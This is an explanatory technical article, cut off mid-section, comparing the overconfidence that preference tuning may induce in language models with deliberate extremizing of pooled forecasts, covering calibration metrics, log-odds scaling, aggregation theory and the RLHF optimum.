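# Does preference tuning push a language model's probabilities too far outward? A comparison with extremizing in forecasting

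## Calibration, extremizing and preference tuning explained

A large language model is a program trained to predict text. At each step it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and these probabilities can be used to measure the model's confidence in an answer. Before release, developers usually train the model further, first on example answers and then on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. The second step, called preference tuning, is meant to make the answers more useful, but it also seems to change the probabilities. For example, a model might give an event a 70% chance before the extra training and answer as though the chance were 95% afterwards.

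Someone who combines many people's probabilities will often average them and then deliberately push the result further from the base rate, which is how often events of that kind normally happen. Statisticians call this extremizing. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, explains that it helps when the forecasters held different pieces of evidence. The case for it weakens as their evidence overlaps more, and eventually it may be better to move the average back towards the base rate. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) works out when. If tuning does something similar to a language model, nobody chose the size of the push, and it is not obvious that any push is justified.

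The shift is large in the small open models where researchers can measure it. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their tuned versions on about 22,000 factual questions. After tuning, wrong answers that the model gave at least 95% probability were 10 to 35 times as common. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, they rose from 38 to 596. The tuned versions had gone through several kinds of training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of preference tuning.

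### Calibration and how to score it

A forecaster is calibrated when probabilities match frequencies, so about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. For a model that answers questions, the same test compares its confidence with how often its answers are right. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, not of a single one. It also differs from accuracy. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) describe a model that is always 70% confident and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users tell which answers to distrust.

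Whether the move from 70% to 95% did harm depends on how often such events occur. If 70 in 100 occur, tuning has made the model overconfident by 25 points, but if 95 in 100 occur, it has corrected the base model's underconfidence.

The Brier score penalizes such errors. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over all forecasts, so lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If such events happen 70% of the time, the average score is 0.21. Forecasts of 95% for the same events average 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true frequency.

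Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, one sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 95% confidence and gets 42 right (70%), and 40 answers at 60% confidence and gets 22 right (55%). The gaps are 25 and 5 points, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.17. For Llama 3.1 8B, Huang and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.018 in the base model and 0.262 in the tuned one. Part of that increase comes from a drop in accuracy, from 55% to 46% on the same questions. A known flaw of ECE is that a model can bring it close to zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

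AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the confidences. If two right answers have confidences of 90% and 60%, and two wrong ones have 70% and 30%, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

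Extremizing stretches all the confidences without reordering them, so it leaves AUROC unchanged, which makes AUROC a useful check on the comparison with preference tuning. Huang and colleagues also tested how well the disagreement among a model's repeated answers separates right from wrong, and found an AUROC of 0.78 in base models and 0.51 in tuned ones. A uniform stretch could produce some of that drop, because a sharp enough model gives the same answer every time, right or wrong, and disagreement then can't separate the two. But a fall almost to chance raises the possibility that tuning did more than stretch the probabilities.

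There is little evidence about the calibration of the largest commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

### The extremizing formula and its relatives

Extremizing works on log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 70% has 0.85, 95% has 2.94 and 30% has −0.85. The scale is convenient because, as Neyman points out, log-odds are units of evidence. Evidence that is twice as likely to appear if the event will happen as if it won't adds about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to the log-odds, whatever the starting probability. It raises 50% to 67% and 90% to 95%. Going from 70% to 95% takes evidence that is about eight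 times as likely to appear if the event will happen as if it won't, and preference tuning supplies no such evidence about most of the events a user might ask about.

To extremize a forecast, one multiplies:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds

The number a is the extremizing factor. Above 1 it pushes outward; below 1 it pulls the forecast back in, which is anti-extremizing. Multiplying log-odds by a is the same as raising the odds to the power a, so in terms of probabilities the formula is

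new p = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report on a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater, uses a = √3, or about 1.73, which comes from the theory of pooling experts' forecasts. At 70%, the log-odds are 0.847. Multiplying by 1.73 gives 1.47, or a probability of about 81%. The same factor moves 55% to 59% and 90% to 98%. Moving 70% to 95% takes a factor of about 3.5.

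The formula treats 50% as the neutral point, as does the formal definition of extremizing in *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015). When the base rate is far from 50%, the formula can move a forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose an event happens 10% of the time and a forecaster has reasons to go as high as 30%. With a = 1.73, the formula changes the forecast to 19%, back towards the base rate. Multiplying the log-odds distance from 10% to 30% by the same factor instead gives a forecast of 54%.

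Platt scaling covers both cases by adding a shift, b:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

Extremizing away from 50% uses b = 0. Extremizing away from a base rate uses b equal to (1 − a) times the log-odds of that base rate. In the example just given, b is 1.61. A shift can also correct a model that leans towards "yes" on everything. For example, with a = 1 and b = −0.3, a forecast of 50% becomes 43%.

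Most users of the method fit both numbers to past forecasts with known outcomes. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), for instance, picks the values that minimize log loss, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The fitted slope also shows whether the original probabilities varied too little (a slope above 1) or too much (a slope below 1). Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace this use to the statistician David Cox, who proposed it as a test of calibration in 1958.

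Temperature scaling is a method from machine learning that, for two outcomes, is the same as the extremizing formula. It divides the model's raw scores by a number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. This raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so the extremizing factor is a = 1/T. A temperature of 0.58 corresponds to a factor of 1.73, and temperatures above 1 make the probabilities less extreme. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) made the method a standard fix for overconfident networks.

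In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that a preference-tuned model looked badly miscalibrated, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. That temperature multiplies the log odds by 0.4, which lowers a probability of 95% to 76%. Tuning had therefore acted roughly like extremizing by a factor of 2.5.

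Language models complicate the equivalence in two ways. First, when there are more than two possible answers, the neutral point is an even split among them. If four options stand at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 raises the leading option to 53%, whereas the two-outcome formula with the matching factor of 2 would lower a 40% forecast to 31%. Second, temperature applies to one token at a time, which matters for longer answers. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token example in which lowering the temperature makes the whole answer less predictable over part of the temperature range. This problem does not arise for one-token answers, such as the letter B.

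### From base model to tuned model

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual order of training. Pretraining produces a base model by rewarding it for putting high probability on the token that comes next in a very large body of text. The penalty is log loss, which is a proper scoring rule like the Brier score, so if a passage continues one way 70% of the time, 70% is the best probability to give. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), keeps the same penalty but replaces the general text with example answers for the model to imitate. Preference tuning instead rewards answers that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with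 a penalty for drifting too far from the version it started from (the reference model). Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The argument that preference tuning sharpens a model's probabilities starts from the fact that neither method rewards the model for matching them to frequencies.

Current practice is messier than this outline. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model whose base training deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces. The feedback used in preference tuning sometimes comes from another model instead of people. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes an Olmo 3 version whose preference data include pairs judged by GPT models. Many developers also add a stage of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics.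 According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), those who build reasoning models often skip preference tuning. Comparisons between a "base" and a "tuned" model may therefore cover quite different kinds of training.

### Four things that could count as a model's belief

To say that the tuned model "believes" 95% is ambiguous, because at least four quantities could go by that name.

The answer probability is the probability of an answer under the model's own output distribution. In a multiple-choice test, it is the probability of the answer's letter, such as B. It is harder to measure in free text because the model's probability is split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", as Kadavath and colleagues note.

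A stated probability is a number that the model writes out, such as "70%". The model produces it token by token like any other text, so it can differ from the answer probability. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reported that for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, stated confidence combined with temperature scaling was generally better calibrated than the models' probabilities, often cutting ECE by more than half. This result may not hold for newer models.

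One can also ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers per question, and if 20 were right, they put the model's chance of answering correctly at two-thirds. For a one-token answer drawn at a temperature of 1, the frequency of an answer converges on the answer probability. The two can differ when the model reasons at length first, or when the same answer appears in several wordings. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) groups differently worded answers by meaning, and finds that base models are well calibrated on that measure when they answer without step-by-step reasoning.

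Finally, researchers can use the internal activations, the numbers inside the network while it processes a question, to train a small classifier that predicts whether the answer will be right. Kadavath and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.86 this way on trivia questions, but they retrained the whole network along with the classifier, so their result partly reflects what a model can learn to signal. *BaseCal* (2026) uses the activations of tuned models to recover calibrated confidence.

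Researchers disagree about tuning partly because they have different ones of these quantities in mind. One view is that tuning sharpens the answer probabilities by concentrating them on answers the model already favours. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) lists this among several explanations for the overconfidence of tuned models. Alur and colleagues hold that tuned models hedge when they state forecasts, writing 0.6 where 0.85 would be right, and that these forecasts therefore need extremizing. A third view, summed up in the title of *Represented but misread* (2026), is that tuning changes what a model reports more than what it represents internally.

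One model could fit all three descriptions. It might put 95% on the token "yes", write "60%" when asked for a forecast, and have activations from which a classifier recovers 70%. But specifying which probability is meant does not settle the argument. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the same factor of √3 to another set of language-model forecasts, and the Brier score got slightly worse, from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

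## When pushing probabilities outward improves a forecast

An average of several people's forecasts can be too moderate even when each person is well calibrated, and extremizing can correct this. A single calibrated forecast doesn't have this problem, so extremizing makes it worse. The right amount of extremizing depends mostly on how much evidence the forecasters share, which is hard to tell from the forecasts alone.

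### One calibrated forecaster

Suppose that when a forecaster gives a probability of p, the event happens a fraction p of the time. Someone then changes every forecast of p to q. The squared error is now (1 − q)² when the event happens and q² when it doesn't, so the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right is the score of the original forecast. The second is the penalty for changing it, which is positive whenever q differs from p.

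Multiplying the log-odds of a 70% forecast by √3 extremizes it to 81.3%. If the true probability is 70%, this worsens the expected Brier score from 0.210 to about 0.223. Moving the forecast to 95% would raise the score about five times as much, because the increase is proportional to the square of the distance from 70%.

The result holds for any calibrated forecaster, however much they know, and for changes in either direction. Extremizing helps a single forecaster only if the original forecasts were underconfident enough. Since a forecast scores better the closer it is to the true frequency, moving 70% to 81% helps only if such events happen more than about 76% of the time, the midpoint between the two. Moving 70% to 95% helps only if they happen more than 82.5% of the time.

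### Two forecasters and a coin

Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, give a simple case in which two calibrated people should end up more confident together than either is alone. A coin has an unknown chance of landing heads, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Someone who sees it land heads once should put the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. (The general rule is the number of heads plus one, divided by the number of flips plus two.)

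Now suppose two people both report 2/3. If they watched the same flip, the second report adds no information and the pooled forecast should stay at 2/3. If they watched different flips, the coin has landed heads twice, and the right forecast is 3/4.

In the second case each person is calibrated but their average is not, because when the average is 2/3, the next flip lands heads three-quarters of the time. Over many such coins, each person's forecasts have an expected Brier score of 0.222, and the averaged forecasts have an expected score of 0.213. Moving an average of 2/3 out to 3/4, and an average of 1/3 out to 1/4, lowers that score to 0.208. But if the two people had watched the same flip, the same adjustment would have raised the score from 0.222 to 0.229. When both say 2/3, their reports don't show whether they watched the same flip or different ones.

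The right answer also depends on how the evidence bears on the event. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives the example of a coin drawn at random from a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed one. The probability that the drawn coin is two-headed is again 2/3 after one flip lands heads, and 4/5 after two separate flips both land heads.

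The difference comes from what the flips have in common. A head is twice as likely from the two-headed coin as from the fair one, and the flips are independent once we know which coin it is. Each head therefore doubles the odds that the coin is two-headed, from even to 2 to 1 and then to 4 to 1, a probability of 4/5. In the first example, the event is another flip, and the earlier flips help predict it only by helping us estimate the coin's unknown bias. The first head doubles the odds that the next flip will be heads. The second multiplies them by only 1.5, because someone who has seen one head already expects more of them. The odds are then 3 to 1, a probability of 3/4.

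The answers differ much more when ten people all report 2/3. If they all saw the same flip, the pooled forecast is 67%. If they saw ten separate flips of the coin with unknown bias, it is 92%, and if they saw ten flips of the coin that may be two-headed, it is 99.9%. In the last case the log-odds add up, which is the same as extremizing their average by a factor of ten.

### How overlap sets the size of the push

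The coin example generalizes. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) proves that any weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is underconfident, extending an earlier result for probabilities by Ranjan and Gneiting. The more evidence calibrated forecasters have, the more their forecasts vary from event to event. A forecaster who knows nothing about individual events always gives the base rate, while one who knows everything always gives 0% or 100%. A forecast that used everyone's evidence would therefore vary at least as much as the best-informed person's forecasts, but an average never varies more than those. The average stays too close to the base rate, unless one person knows everything the others know and gets all the weight. The median has a similar problem.

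Satopää and colleagues assume that every forecaster is calibrated and that forecasters disagree only because they use different evidence. The usual defence of averaging instead treats forecasters as people reading the same instrument with random errors. In that case, the errors cancel in the average and there is no reason to extremize.

In their model, the evidence about an event consists of very many tiny pieces, some positive and some negative. The event happens if their total is above zero, which makes the base rate 50%. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces and works out the probability that the total is positive. The ideal pooled forecast is the one a person would give if they saw all of the forecasters' pieces.

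When everyone has the same amount of evidence and every pair shares the same proportion of it, there is an exact formula for the best forecast that one can make from the reported probabilities. It uses z-scores, which behave much like log-odds (a probability of 50% has a z-score of 0, and 70% has 0.52). One averages the forecasters' z-scores and multiplies by

γ × √((1 − δ) / (1 − γδ)), where γ = N / (1 + (N − 1)λ)

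Here N is the number of forecasters, δ is the share of all the evidence that each one has, and λ is the share of one forecaster's evidence that any other forecaster also has. The quantity γ can be read as the effective number of independent forecasters. It equals N if they share no evidence and 1 if they all have the same evidence. The square root pushes the probability further outward, because a group that together has more of the evidence has less uncertainty left.

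Suppose two forecasters each have 30% of the evidence, and both say 70%. The formula gives:

| Evidence in common | Multiplier | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.65 | 92% |
| Half | 1.44 | 77% |
| Nine-tenths | 1.06 | 71% |
| All | 1.00 | 70% |

Most of the benefit of pushing probabilities outward disappears by the time forecasters share half of their evidence. Satopää and colleagues describe a spectrum from averaging to voting. The average is already right when all the forecasters have the same evidence. If they share none, the best rule adds up their evidence like votes, giving stronger evidence more weight, and then pushes the result further out according to how much the group knows in total.

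They also show that, when forecasters know different things, pushing the average z-score slightly outward is more likely to help than to hurt. This partly explains why extremizing so often works in practice. But the result assumes calibrated forecasters and a 50% base rate, and the ideal adjustment for a particular event can take any value, including one that pulls the forecast inward.

### When averaging is overconfident

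*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* looks at the same problem by separating three kinds of information: what everyone knows at the start, including the person combining the forecasts; what each expert knows privately; and what all the experts know but that person does not. An average counts the first and third kinds once for every expert. Repeating the first pulls the average towards the base rate, while repeating the third pulls it in whatever direction that evidence points.

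One of its examples shows how the two errors work in opposite directions. Two experts are predicting whether a borrower will default. At the start, every default rate is equally likely, so the base rate is 50%. Each expert has seen the outcomes of two earlier loans. The first saw two defaults and forecasts 75%. The second saw one default and one repayment and forecasts 50%, so the average forecast is 62.5%.

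If the experts saw four different loans, three of them defaulted, and the right forecast is 4/6, or about 67%. The average is too cautious because it counts the starting assumption twice. But suppose both experts saw one of the same loans. That loan must have defaulted, since the first expert saw only defaults, so there were two defaults and one repayment in total. The right forecast is then 3/5, or 60%. The average is now too extreme, because it also counts the shared default twice and this error outweighs the one from the starting assumption, so the correct step is to anti-extremize.

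Shared evidence doesn't always mean the average should be pulled inward. If the second expert had also said 3/4, with one loan in common, the two would have seen three defaults in three loans, and the right forecast would be 80%, above their average of 75%. In this example, pulling inward is right when the experts' private evidence cancels out and only the shared evidence is left. This is compatible with Satopää and Ungar's theorem, under which averages vary too little across all the forecasts taken together, though any one average need not be too cautious.

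Anti-extremizing can be optimal even when forecasters share no evidence. Suppose the base rate is 19% and two experts forecast 36% and 5%. Their average is 20.5%, slightly above the base rate. But the 5% forecast can be stronger evidence than the 36% forecast, even though it is closer to the base rate in percentage points, so the combined evidence may support a probability below the base rate.

How often this matters depends on the forecasters. The paper points out that experts often have similar training or use similar models, and that statistical models trained on the same data tend to pick up the same features. Such groups may need little or no extremizing.

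### Where the square root of 3 comes from

In most real cases, nobody knows how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps, so Neyman and Roughgarden ask which rule does best in the worst case. They measure how much a rule reduces the expected squared error compared with always giving the prior (here, the base rate or long-run average). They then divide this by the reduction that someone with all the forecasters' evidence could achieve.

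Without some restriction on the evidence, no rule for adjusting forecasts can guarantee an improvement. Suppose two people each see a random bit, 0 or 1, and the event happens if the bits differ. Each person alone has to forecast 50%, even though the two bits together determine the answer. No adjustment of the two forecasts can recover that answer, because an average of 50% doesn't show which way to push.

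Neyman and Roughgarden exclude such cases by requiring the experts' evidence to be substitutable, meaning roughly that each new piece of evidence adds less the more one already knows. The obvious version of this condition is too weak. It allows a case in which evidence is useless until enough experts combine it, and in that case no rule is guaranteed to do better than picking an expert at random. They therefore use a stronger condition. For any two groups of experts, telling both groups what one more expert knows must not, on average, make the first group worse at predicting what the second believes. Neyman later showed that this condition holds whenever the quantity being forecast is a sum of independent pieces of evidence, however the pieces are distributed among the experts.

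Under this condition, they prove guarantees for the plain average, which needs no knowledge of the prior, and for an extremized average, which does. The extremized version is

new forecast = prior + d × (average − prior)

and the factor d depends only on the number of experts, k:

d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2) / (k² − k − 1)

| Experts | Guarantee, one expert at random | Guarantee, average | Guarantee, extremized average | Factor d |
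|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 76% | 1.29 |
| 4 | 25% | 41% | 49% | 1.48 |
| 7 | 14% | 25% | 31% | 1.58 |

As the number of experts grows, d approaches √3, or about 1.73. The guaranteed share falls because more experts hold more evidence between them, which makes the ideal harder to approach. With seven experts, extremizing, which uses the prior, guarantees 31%, while no rule that ignores the prior can guarantee more than 26.5%.

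The factor stays modest because it has to work both for experts with separate evidence and for experts who all know the same thing. Neyman and Roughgarden show how much this compromise loses with an example in which k experts estimate the sum of k signals, and each expert sees one. The right factor is k if the signals are all independent and 1 if they are all identical. For someone who doesn't know which of the two is true, the best fixed factor is 2k/(k + 1). For ten experts this is about 1.8, and in either case it gives only a third of the improvement that the right factor would give.

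Knowing how the experts' evidence overlaps often doesn't solve the problem. Neyman gives an example in which each expert has one private piece of evidence and all of them share one more piece of the same size. Someone who knows exactly how the evidence is arranged still faces the same limit, because they can't tell from a single reported number how much of it came from the private piece and how much from the shared one.

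The best factor in that example is again 2k/(k + 1), which is also the value of γ in the formula of Satopää and colleagues when half of the evidence is shared. For quantities of this kind, γ is the ideal factor, and it approaches 1/λ in a large group. A large group would therefore need a factor of √3 if any two members shared about 58% of their evidence. This may well be a sensible guess for a group one knows nothing about, but it is easy to think of groups with much more or much less overlap.

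The value √3 comes from maximizing a provable guarantee. For two experts, no rule can offer a better guarantee, but for larger groups there is a gap between what Neyman and Roughgarden prove achievable and what they prove impossible, so some other factor might do better.

The theorem is also about estimates of quantities such as economic growth, and its factor multiplies the average's distance from the prior, not its log-odds. Applied to probabilities, the rule can give impossible answers, such as 119% when the prior is 50% and the average is 90%. Neyman leaves open what the equivalent rule for probabilities would be. Alur and colleagues multiply the log-odds of language-model forecasts by √3, which avoids impossible answers, but the theorem does not cover this method.

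The formula applies to a group of forecasters. With k = 1, it gives d = 1, which agrees with the proof for a single calibrated forecaster.

### Why the anchor matters

Neyman and Roughgarden's rule pushes forecasts away from the prior. The simplest log-odds formula pushes them away from 50% instead, which can move a forecast the wrong way when an event is rare. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* gives the example of rain in Phoenix, Arizona, where the base rate is about 10% a day. Extremizing a 40% forecast by a factor of √3 on the log-odds scale gives 71% if it is pushed away from the base rate, but 33% if it is pushed away from 50%.

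Suppose the base rate is 10% and two forecasters both say 40%, for separate reasons. The base rate corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, and 40% to odds of 2 to 3, so each forecaster has evidence that multiplies the odds by six. If the two pieces of evidence are independent in the same way as the flips of the possibly two-headed coin, together they multiply the odds by 36, giving odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. Doubling the log-odds of 40% with 50% as the anchor gives 31%, which is lower than either forecast. For k forecasters with independent evidence of this kind, the combined log-odds are the sum of their log-odds minus k − 1 times the log-odds of the base rate, so that the base rate counts only once.

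The base rate for daily rain is easy to look up. It is much less clear for a question such as whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali by a certain date, which forecasters had to answer in 2013. One could use the share of questions in a tournament that resolve "yes", but that share depends partly on how the organizers phrased them.

Another option is to estimate the anchor from past data, as Platt scaling does. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* builds the base rate into its method and applies it to three machine-learning models' forecasts of mortgage defaults (base rate 8.5%) and defective used cars (12.3%). The method was more accurate than existing ones on both. But it also uses a more flexible curve, so the base rate may not account for all of the improvement.

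### Evidence from human forecasters

Most of the evidence on extremizing comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of people to forecast world events between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts were part of a tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. In 2014, Satopää and others introduced the logit aggregator, which became a standard method in this field. It averages the forecasters' log-odds and multiplies the result by a factor fitted to past questions.

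Powell, Satopää and colleagues, in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, fitted a similar method to 462 of the project's questions, with an average of about 500 forecasters each. They averaged the probabilities and then multiplied the log-odds of that average by a fitted factor of about 3.4, with a shift. To test the method on new questions, they repeatedly fitted it to nine-tenths of the questions and tested it on the rest. The Brier score fell from 0.098 for the plain average to 0.061 for the extremized one.

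Ignoring the shift, multiplying the log odds by 3.4 turns 70% into 95%. That change was roughly right for the average of 500 people's forecasts, but it would be a serious mistake for a single calibrated forecaster.

The factor is so large partly because it is applied to an average of probabilities. When some forecasters are very confident, averaging probabilities gives a more cautious result than averaging log-odds. For example, forecasts of 60%, 90% and 99% have an average of 83%, but averaging their log-odds gives 92%. A factor chosen for averaged probabilities would therefore be too large for averaged log-odds. The factor may also be correcting for underconfidence in the individual forecasters as well as for their separate evidence, since both would make it larger.

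Extremizing improved the forecasts on about 85% of the questions and made them worse on the rest. It can't help when the average is on the wrong side of the anchor, because it pushes the forecast further from the outcome. With an anchor of 50%, the plain average was on the wrong side for about 9% of the questions. For example, if an event with an average forecast of 70% doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.49 without extremizing and 0.90 with a factor of 3.4.

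Powell and colleagues reduced this problem by accounting for the shape of the distribution of forecasts. A small group who strongly disagree with the majority stretches one tail, and in these data such groups tended to be well informed. Adding a term for this skew lowered the Brier score further, to 0.046, and put the forecast on the right side of 50% for 95% of the questions. This suggests that a few people held much of the useful information. A single factor applied to the average can't use that, because it leaves everyone's relative weight unchanged.

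The gains were much smaller among the project's best forecasters. Satopää and colleagues tested their model on 44 "superforecasters", chosen for their results in the previous year, who answered 123 questions, with about 24 forecasts per question. The model estimates the overlap from the forecasts on each question alone, without past outcomes. Its Brier score was 0.123, compared with 0.128 for averaged log-odds and 0.132 for averaged probabilities. One would expect this order if extremizing helped, but with so few questions the differences could be due to chance.

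### Does a fitted factor carry over to new questions?

Two results suggest that pushing probabilities outward also helps on new questions. Powell and colleagues measured the improvement on questions left out of the fitting. They also fitted the same method to a very different set of data, in which about 100 people judged whether each of 500 general-knowledge statements was true. The best factor was about 4, not far from the 3.4 for world events, and only the shift differed significantly between the two datasets. It differed because people were too inclined to believe the statements. The average forecast was above 50% for about three-quarters of them, but only half were true.

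The factor of √3 comes from a worst-case argument that uses no data, but Neyman notes that it is consistent with what Satopää and Ungar found in real forecasts of quantities.

However, Powell and colleagues' held-out questions came from the same tournament and the same pool of people as the ones they used for fitting. Their test shows that the factor carries over to new questions for a similar crowd, but not that it carries over to a different crowd. Satopää and colleagues report that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing. They attribute this to team members knowing a lot and sharing it with each other, so that each forecast already contains most of what the group knows. Extremizing such a team's average forecast by a factor of 3.4 would make it badly overconfident.

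They also found that forecasts from people who rated their own expertise more highly needed less extremizing. In their model, greater knowledge by itself should call for more extremizing, so they have to assume that these people's evidence also overlapped more. That assumption is plausible, but the need for it shows how hard it would be to predict the right factor for a new group from a general description of its members. More broadly, Satopää and colleagues complain that fitted factors can overfit past data and do little to explain why they work.

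The two sides are compatible if the factor depends mainly on the crowd and the averaging method, and less on the subject. It is then reasonable to reuse the factor when similar people answer new questions and their forecasts are combined in the same way. The factor needs refitting if the number of forecasters, how much they talk to each other, or the kind of average changes. A factor fitted to a crowd does not apply to a single forecaster, and there is no reason to use anything other than 1 unless that forecaster's own record shows underconfidence.

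## The view that preference tuning sharpens probabilities

A base model answering a question is a single forecaster. If its probabilities are well calibrated, the best extremizing factor is 1. On one view, preference tuning applies a larger factor. This view rests on the mathematics of the training objective and on evidence that raters like familiar text. Together, these imply that tuning sharpens the model's original probabilities by an amount that depends on the raters' tastes and on a setting that developers choose for other reasons.

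### The early evidence

The best-known example is in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023. OpenAI tested the model on part of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, before and after post-training (all the training that follows the base stage). In the report's calibration plots, the ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.074. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't show how much preference tuning contributed.

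Kadavath and colleagues used a temperature of 2.5 to largely correct the calibration of an assistant trained by RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The same temperature worked on all three evaluations, as one would expect if tuning had stretched all the log-odds by a similar factor. They add that in earlier tests of gender bias, tuned models also scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature. They attribute this to reinforcement learning's tendency to collapse a model's predictions towards whatever behaviour earns the most reward. But they call the test a quick experiment, and they warn that heavier training might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can fix.

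*DiCal* (2026) reports a similar loss of calibration on MMLU in post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Preference tuning is a plausible cause, since *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found worse calibration in a DPO-trained version of one small model than in a version trained only by imitation. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* considers the chat format as another possible cause.

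### What preference tuning aims for

In RLHF, a reward model gives each answer y a score r(y). The developer then trains the language model to maximize

average reward − β × KL(tuned model, reference model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Here it is the logarithm of the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the reference model's, averaged over the tuned model's answers. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

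Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that without the KL penalty, the best strategy would be to put all the probability on the single answer with the highest reward, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. If 51% of raters preferred one of two answers, the model would always give that one.

With the penalty, the optimum has a simple formula. Write π(y) for the tuned model's probability of an answer and π₀(y) for the reference model's. The quantity to maximize is the sum, over all answers, of

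π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

Since r(y) is the same as β log exp(r(y)/β), one can move the reward inside the logarithm, which turns each term into

−β × π(y) × log( π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)) )

The expression π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) is nearly a probability distribution, but its values don't sum to one. Let Z be their sum, and let π*(y) be the same expression divided by Z. The whole objective then equals

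β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The tuned model has no influence on the first part. The second part is a penalty for differing from π*, and it disappears only when the tuned model equals π*. The optimum is therefore

tuned probability = reference probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

DPO has no separate reward model, but it relies on the same formula.

The Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of preferences, gives the rewards a natural scale. The difference in reward between two answers is the log-odds that a rater prefers the first. If 70% of raters prefer it, the difference is 0.85. With β = 1, tuning multiplies the odds of the first answer relative to the second by 7/3, or about 2.3. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800.

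### Raters' taste for typical text

Under the formula, tuning sharpens the probabilities if answers that are already more probable under the reference model also tend to receive higher rewards. If every answer received the same reward, the tuned probabilities would equal the reference ones, so the formula alone does not imply sharpening.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they do. Psychologists have long found that people like things they have met before, and that they judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting preference typicality bias. A base model's probabilities offer a rough measure of how typical a text is, so they write the reward as

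reward = true usefulness + α × log(reference probability)

plus a noise term that depends only on the question and cancels out. A positive α means that raters favour the more typical of two equally useful answers.

They tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings of each response's correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the response to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A response one standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to win than a response one standard deviation less typical than its rival. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness instead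 of matching on it, the estimates fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

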